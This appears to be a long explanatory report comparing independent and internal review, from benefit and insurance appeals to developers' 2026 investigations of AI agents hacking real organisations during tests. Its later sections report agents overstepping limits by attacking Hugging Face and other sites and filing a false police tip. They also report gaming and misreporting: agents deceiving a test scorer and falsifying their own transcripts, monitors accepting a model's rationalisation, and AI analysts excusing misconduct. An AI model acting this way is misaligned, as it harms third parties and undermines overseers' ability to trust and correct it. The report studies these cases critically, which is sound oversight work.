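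The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If only people with the strongest cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen. The continued high rate suggests that many of the denials nobody appealed were also wrong, although insurers changed their approval rules over the same years.

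KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This does not show that the rate fell, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers and gives more weight to those with more members. The 2025 figures come from new public reports in which insurers don't have to give the number of appeals, so the figures can't be used to calculate a range like the one for 2024.

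The inspector general of the US health department collected more detailed data from 19 companies on three kinds of care after a hospital stay for June 2024. These companies had about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The last column of the table uses the same calculation as before.

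| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as the others, but the minimum share of wrong denials is only slightly higher, because fewer people appealed. Even when an appeal succeeds, the denial can delay care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that a denial delayed these kinds of care by five to six days on average.

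KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse some denials to protect their plans' public quality ratings, which suffer when the independent reviewer disagrees with the insurer. Such a reversal doesn't show that the insurer thought its denial was wrong.

Outside reviewers see only the denials that an insurer has refused to reverse. In New York, they closed 51,394 health insurance appeals between May 2019 and December 2025 and overturned 46.7% of the denials, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts*. The insurers had already refused these patients twice. In a study described in Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, reviewers overturned most denials in California but upheld more than two-thirds in Washington. Few cases reach outside reviewers because fewer than 1% of patients pursue an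 appeal through every internal stage.

### What the figures reveal about algorithms

Much of the argument about algorithms in Medicare Advantage concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles requests for several insurers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests in its data and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

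naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates what care a patient will need. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide on admissions and lengths of stay. The company told the journalists Ross and Herman that its tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps inform families and care staff.

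A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, as the company began using the nH Predict software. A document published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025) summarises this finding and mentions a 2023 lawsuit over the software. The timing makes the software a plausible cause, but UnitedHealth could also have changed its rules or staff during those years.

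LeadingAge cites the 97% figure as evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong, which mistakes an overturn rate for an error rate. naviHealth's rate was also only slightly higher than the 95% for all 19 companies combined. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers would need to know what the software predicted for each patient and whether the person handling the request followed the prediction. The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on every request, including the type of care and the contractor. Those two details would help to compare companies, but they would not show how much the software influenced decisions.

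### British disability benefit and new evidence

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. A case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides each claim, usually after a health professional has assessed the claimant, so the appeal figures cover decisions made by people rather than software. They are still useful for comparing internal and external review because claimants must ask the DWP to reconsider a decision before they can go to a tribunal, and the DWP tracks the same decisions through both stages.

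The table covers decisions in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025 that followed an assessment. The figures come from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026).

| Stage | New claims and transfers from an older benefit | Reviews of existing awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests for reconsideration | 710,000 | 300,000 |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
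| Reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals the department conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Tribunal hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions that a tribunal overturned | 3% | 1% |

The 16% and the 65% cover different groups of cases, so comparing them doesn't show that the tribunal is four times as willing to correct a mistake. The tribunal hears only the cases in which the claimant was still dissatisfied after reconsideration, chose to continue, and didn't receive a concession. It is sounder to conclude that when the department stood by its decision all the way to a hearing, the tribunal disagreed with it about two times in three.

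Some of this disagreement may come from new evidence. A claimant may bring a doctor's letter that the department never saw, or explain at the hearing what she can't do. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January that year to 39% in December. Other changes may have contributed, but greater independence can't explain the rise, because the department reviewed its own decisions throughout.

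The concessions are harder to interpret. The department had an earlier chance to reconsider these cases but changed its decisions only after the claimants appealed. Some claimants probably sent new evidence with their appeals. In other cases, officials may have read the file more carefully because they faced defending the decision at a hearing.

### Platform moderation and uncontested cases

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a social media platform about its decision to remove a post, leave it up or suspend an account, and can take the dispute to a certified outside body. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally during the law's first two years.

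Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and it decided 10,285. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the outcomes were:

- **Upheld after review:** 1,193
- **Overturned after review:** 1,714
- **Default decision for the user:** 7,378, mostly because the platform did not send the disputed content

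The Centre's staff overturned 59% of the 2,907 cases they reviewed. Counting default decisions as overturned would raise the rate to 88%, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to respond. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Some platforms told the Centre that they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension.

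Outside dispute bodies are difficult to compare by how often they rule against platforms. User Rights, a second dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. User Rights might be more sympathetic to users than Appeals Centre Europe, but it might also receive different disputes or treat a platform's silence differently.

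The types of dispute also affect any comparison with the platforms' own 30%. Most of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed were about posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of those cases and in 52% of the cases about removed posts.

The outcome of an appeal also depends on the test applied. Appeals Centre Europe assesses whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account, and does not rule on whether content is illegal. The Centre and a court could therefore reach different decisions on the same removal without either making a mistake. A successful appeal does not guarantee a remedy, because the Centre's decisions are not binding. Platforms also do not consistently report whether they have followed them.

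### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan officials eventually reviewed tens of thousands of automated decisions that nobody had appealed. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties, often without any staff involvement. The penalties could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state seized tax refunds and part of people's wages to collect them, according to Government Technology. The state demanded about $27,000 from Terri Sims of Kalamazoo, who had received $6,800 in benefits.

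The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in August 2015. It confirmed the change when it settled a federal lawsuit, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

By then the agency had begun to review its old cases. It conducted the review with the US Department of Labor, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had asked for it. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the review reversed 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings, but wrongly credits it to the state's Auditor General.

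| Who reviewed the findings | Which cases | Share not confirmed as fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency staff, 2015 | 7,328 cases that the agency took back from judges after people had appealed | 92% |
| Agency and US Department of Labor, 2016 | 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone | 93% |
| Agency, final count in 2017 | 40,195 computer-only cases that nobody had appealed | 85% |
| Agency, final count in 2017 | 22,589 cases that the computer had flagged and staff had then handled, also without an appeal | 44% |

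The first row comes from FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015), and the last two from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The final count probably includes the cases from the 2016 review. Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 (70%) of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

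Ordinary appeal statistics cover only people who appeal, but these figures also cover people who did not. Agency staff rejected 85% of computer-only findings among people who had not appealed, nearly the same share as among people who had (92%). Failure to appeal was therefore not a sign that a person had committed fraud.

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency cleared Sims of fraud but still tried to recover the original $6,800. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud accusations that the agency later judged to be wrong, not the share of debts that were wrong.

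The agency was also applying a different rule from its original one. Midway through its review of the cases staff had handled, it explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversed cases, staff had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed quarterly averaging. In another 15%, the agency had obtained new information from the claimant.

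The agency didn't choose at random which cases to send to staff, and those cases may have contained stronger evidence of fraud. The lower reversal rate for cases that staff handled (44%) therefore doesn't prove that human involvement halved the mistakes. It doesn't prove automation bias either, because staff who averaged wages may have been following the agency's rules rather than overlooking evidence.

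Administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers every kind of unemployment dispute, so it doesn't show that the agency reviewed its own decisions more strictly than the judges did. The agency was also under unusual pressure from news coverage, Levin and the lawsuit to find mistakes, and its new leaders had little reason to defend findings made under their predecessors.

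### An audit that would isolate independence

The order of review affects overturn rates even when both reviewers are equally good. If an agency's own reviewer goes first and corrects the obvious mistakes, the outside reviewer receives mostly doubtful cases. Measuring the effect of independence would require both reviewers to judge the same cases from the start.

Joan Pryce's benefits agency could draw 1,000 stopped payments at random, whether or not the claimants had objected. It would make two identical copies of each file and give one to its own reviewers and the other to an outside body. Both would apply the same rules, and neither would see the other's answers. Suppose this was the result:

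| | Outside body finds a mistake | Outside body finds no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agency finds a mistake** | 80 | 20 |
| **Agency finds no mistake** | 170 | 730 |

The agency's reviewers found mistakes in 10% of the files, and the outside body found mistakes in 25%. The margin of error on this 15-point difference is about 2.5 points. Selective appeals, new evidence, different legal tests and uncontested cases could not explain the difference.

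The difference might still come from the reviewers' skill or training. The agency could rule this out by recruiting all reviewers from one pool and randomly assigning each to work for the agency or the outside body. The two groups would then differ mainly in who employs them and decides whether to keep them on.

A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since the outside body might report mistakes where there were none. For the 190 files where the two reviews disagreed, the agency could ask employers for the original pay records. It should also check some of the files where they agreed, in case both had missed the same mistake. A separate sample of approved payments would reveal mistakes in claimants' favour.

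This audit would not measure how the prospect of outside review affects internal reviewers. The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers examine their own denials more carefully because outside review is automatic. In KFF's 2025 data, these insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent denials that people appealed. The rate was 47% in privately run plans under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal marketplace. Neither of these has automatic outside review, but the programmes also differ in the patients and treatments they cover.

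An agency could test the suggestion by randomly selecting half of its appeals and telling its reviewers that any denial they uphold in that half will go to an outside body. If they overturned more denials in that half than in the other, the prospect of outside review would be the likely cause. The agency could then check the pay records in both halves to see whether the reviewers were correcting more mistakes or just conceding cases to avoid outside review.

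## How AI developers and outside investigators reviewed harmful actions by AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Appeal statistics would not have revealed these cases, because the victims had no decision to appeal and some hadn't noticed the break-ins. Each company was the developer, deployer and operator of the models it was testing, and held most of the evidence.

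OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, reporting on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reversed the main conclusion of its self-review six weeks later. OpenAI also reviewed itself, but let outside researchers examine part of the evidence.

### Anthropic's first verdict

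In the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, an agent had to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and it attacked real organisations.

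The first review was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began it on 23 July, halted all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a break-in. Staff tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July. The two organisations they reached had not detected anything.

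Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure would mean that the model itself tended to act in ways its developer did not want. The distinction matters because a company can close an open connection quickly, while a bad tendency in the model may reach every customer who uses it.

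Anthropic also cited the practice of blameless review and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Blameless reviews protect staff so that they will speak freely, and that purpose does not justify leniency toward a model.

Some of the evidence in the July report already conflicted with Anthropic's view that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. Anthropic described both cases but still held its view. It was encouraged by a third model, an internal research prototype, which stopped when it realised that its target was real.

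### How the verdict changed

On 9 September Anthropic published a reassessment. In its first search, it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had missed some of them. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest one in the July report.

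Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four serious incidents and no others. However, four known incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that catches 80% of serious incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time.

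The larger change concerned what the models had believed. In July Anthropic had accepted that Claude thought it was in a simulation because its chain of thought repeatedly said so. In September the company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely on the basis of Claude's own statements. It put the mistake down to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. This time researchers tested those beliefs:

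- **Editing the evidence.** They restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript after changing what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Removing the context.** They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from the run, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
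- **Repeating the good outcome.** They restarted the research prototype that had stopped by itself. In most of the repeats it continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.

They also asked the models follow-up questions and examined their internal activity, but this evidence was weaker. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

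The faults differed between models. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or hidden evidence. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training, and it had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

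Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a harsher verdict on its own product, but it did so as METR's investigation approached and members of Congress asked questions. The reversal is therefore poor evidence of what the company would have done without that pressure. The operational explanation also appeared in a letter to Congress, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that statement, according to a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

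Anthropic had assured Congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three incidents. He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic's own tests in September only partly supported the claim. One product's filters would have blocked all three incidents, and another safeguard would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated, the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now study the most worrying case but not the others.

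### The false police tip

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

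In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to press coverage in October.

The two reports are consistent, since the September search had found no further incidents of similar or greater severity, and a tip that went to spam may be less severe. But Anthropic set the threshold for a serious incident itself, and a police force may reasonably want to know about a false murder tip that a developer considers minor.

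### OpenAI's account of its own failure

When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that staff had seen signs of trouble for almost two months:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
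- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July.** After an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
- **17 July.** Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
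- **19 and 20 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and it found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after three of these opportunities to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

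The report is least informative where OpenAI says that the existence and significance of the message board "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. Thompson objected to the same kind of sentence in the report on the September 11 attacks, because readers can't tell who failed to pass on the information or whose job needs to change. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

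OpenAI disclosed more about the models. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier scenario", because the tendencies behind it had been growing for some time, even though the particular combination of events may have been rare.

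On *LessWrong*, a forum where many AI researchers write, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, unlike METR's, and treats the problem as mostly ordinary. OpenAI's accompanying article does quote some of the reasoning, but OpenAI chose the passages.

### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI also invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

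| Term | What applied |
| --- | --- |
| Investigators | Two METR employees and one from Redwood |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, although the original plan was two days |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, agreed beforehand, including one that OpenAI had asked for on whether the test itself contributed |
| Excluded | Earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes |
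| Payment | None, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Main model | No access; OpenAI said that it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information; METR could describe the terms and state whether important material was missing |

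The agreed period was longer than the 7 to 13 July given in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although almost all the transcripts come from those days.

Because of the exclusions, OpenAI was largely left to review the warnings of May and June itself. METR studied the agents' behaviour but did not assess why staff had let the tests continue, which is the question that matters most for holding people to account. Nobody outside the company publicly examined its managers' behaviour at that stage.

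The investigation was limited, but it improved because METR kept questioning the evidence. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then another 200, which its staff had selected. METR sampled 15 messages about the attack and tried to find the agents that had written them, but it could trace only 3 to the transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

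OpenAI then gave METR almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI chose them using a simple search that METR could check. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for 6 of the others. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

METR's findings changed with the fuller set, which showed that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts. METR identified 96 cases, about 7% of the set, all of which looked like small experiments. Investigators could therefore be wrong to assume that a transcript is accurate, and METR could not rule out subtler falsification that it had missed.

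METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that did.

The two reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI stressed that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could deceive the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 had this as their main motive, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and many agents had both motives.

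### AI models as investigators

METR had too much evidence to read unaided, so it delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what it could. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

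GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. All or nearly all of the others were instances of the internal model that METR could not use. METR's analysts were in effect new copies of a model that took part, with any blind spots that came from its training.

The analysts made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They were also lenient. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have been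 too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

METR did not see any analysts lie, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It judged that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

This leniency affects some findings more than others. A lenient analyst is unlikely to have greatly exaggerated the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. But METR also reported that agents rarely seemed to think about deceiving humans, and a lenient analyst could easily produce that result. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, although they also used automated monitoring.

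Investigators could measure the problem by mixing in transcripts whose misconduct people had already classified and counting how many the analysts excused. They could also give the same transcripts to a model from another developer. Both models might miss the same misconduct, but investigators with limited time could use disagreements to choose which transcripts to read themselves.

### Was limited access better than none?

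A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the *LessWrong* copy of METR's report, praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board and to be free from editing by the company, with both required by law if necessary.

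METR's own account partly supports the criticism. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement during editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

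Outside investigators who fear losing access to a company depend on it even when it doesn't pay them. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR relies on donations and refuses payment from AI companies, but that the companies give it access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could stop inviting METR to investigate, much as the Post Office dismissed Second Sight.

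Personal ties are another possible source of bias. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. The article is hostile and does not identify any finding that the connection distorted. Still, whether such ties create bias is a fair question by the standard Britain sets for members of its public inquiries.

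The case for accepting limited access is that METR discovered things the public would otherwise have had to take OpenAI's word for or might never have learned. It showed that the first transcripts were incomplete, obtained a much better set and gave a different account of the agents' motives. It also listed what it had not examined, so readers can judge how much weight to give the review. But they may wrongly treat it as a verdict on questions it didn't cover, such as whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly.

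### METR's proposal and its later reviews

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations and be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

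The August investigation fell well short of this. METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had a sound safety reason for locking the main model away, but METR therefore could not restart it under altered conditions. Restarting models in this way overturned much of Anthropic's July verdict.

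METR has also reviewed developers' general claims about safety. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In a further review, listed in its *Updates* and dated 20 October, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's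 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with the company that the risk was low but rejected much of the company's argument. Its more useful finding was that this reassurance may no longer hold as the models improve.

As of 23 November, METR had not listed its investigation of the four Anthropic incidents among its publications. On 9 September, Anthropic had announced an initial eight-week agreement that could be extended, so a delay does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

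### Scoring the reviews

The table scores each review on the four parts of independence. A 0 means the developer controlled that part, a 1 means control was shared or limited, and a 2 means the outside reviewer controlled it.

| Review | Appointment and pay | Scope | Evidence | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July and September | 0: its own staff | 0 | 0 | 0: later released one full transcript |
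| OpenAI, August | 0: staff, plus advisers whom it hired | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI, August | 1: invited and unpaid, with free model use | 1: agreed questions, dates set by OpenAI | 1: OpenAI supplied it, METR tested its completeness | 1: OpenAI could redact, METR could say so |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, October | 1: unpaid, but dependent on access | 1: one section of a report that Anthropic wrote | 1: saw more than the public, through Anthropic | 1: some examples withheld |
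| METR on Anthropic's incidents, unpublished | 1: chosen by Anthropic | 1: can look beyond the dates of the incidents | 1: wide access to transcripts and staff | Terms not public |

No review scored a 2 on any criterion. Using the security firm CrowdStrike doesn't raise OpenAI's score, because the firm was helping OpenAI's lawyers and published no findings of its own.

The scores do not measure accuracy. Anthropic's July and September reviews have the same score, but the September review was much better because staff took more time, searched more widely and tested the model's explanations. Independence matters most when the developer does not want to investigate more thoroughly. How OpenAI handled the early warnings is the clearest example here of a question that needs an outside reviewer.

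METR's unpublished investigation should allow a more direct comparison, since METR and Anthropic will have studied the same incidents. A blind audit of the kind Joan Pryce's agency could run would provide a better comparison, because METR began after Anthropic had published its conclusions, and any agreement could partly reflect Anthropic's influence. Disagreement would be more informative, especially about the January incident, which Anthropic assessed only briefly.

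## Tests of AI models judging their own actions

METR found its AI analysts lenient, but a single investigation could not show whether this was because they were copies of a model that had joined the attack. Researchers can test this more directly by showing a model the same action twice, once as its own and once as text from somebody else, and comparing the verdicts.

### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more leniently when the action appears as its own. The models rated how correct or how risky an action was, usually from 0 to 10, in three formats:

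- **Neutral.** The action appears in a new conversation, in a message from a user.
- **Previous turn.** The action appears as something the model has already written, and a user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the action and rates it in a single response.

In the test of correctness, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) to fix reported bugs in real software. Each project's own tests showed whether a patch worked. Khullar and colleagues scored the ratings using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 1 means the ratings separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

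For GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. In pairs of one passing and one failing patch, GPT-5 rated the failing patch higher about 1 time in 100 when the patches looked like a user's, and about 11 times in 100 when it rated each patch in the same turn it wrote it. Its ratings rose mainly for the patches that failed.

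Khullar and colleagues planted instructions in code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that appeared as its own. In a simulated office where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral format and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals towards a harsher verdict were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

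### Authorship labels and prewritten tests

Merely telling a model that it had written a patch caused little bias. In the neutral format, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The large shifts came when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own work and the model really had written it. Khullar and colleagues think that models somehow recognise their own answers, but did not find out how. The effect of labels may depend on the task, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they do sway AI judges.

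This bias is easy to miss in testing. Suppose a company wants its coding agent to approve its own patches, and first tests the agent on 500 patches that programmers have already sorted into safe and unsafe. Other people and other models wrote those patches, so the bias hardly appears, and the company overestimates how accurately the agent will judge its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. A fair test would have the agent write new patches and rate each one twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one.

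Some prewritten material produced the bias, including a set of 200 computer tasks with phishing emails and fake virus warnings. But with prewritten essays, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the text was presented as their own. The conversations in all these tests were short, and the models rarely did anything seriously wrong without prompting, so the size of the bias in a long piece of real work is unknown.

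### Errors that a model could correct but leaves alone

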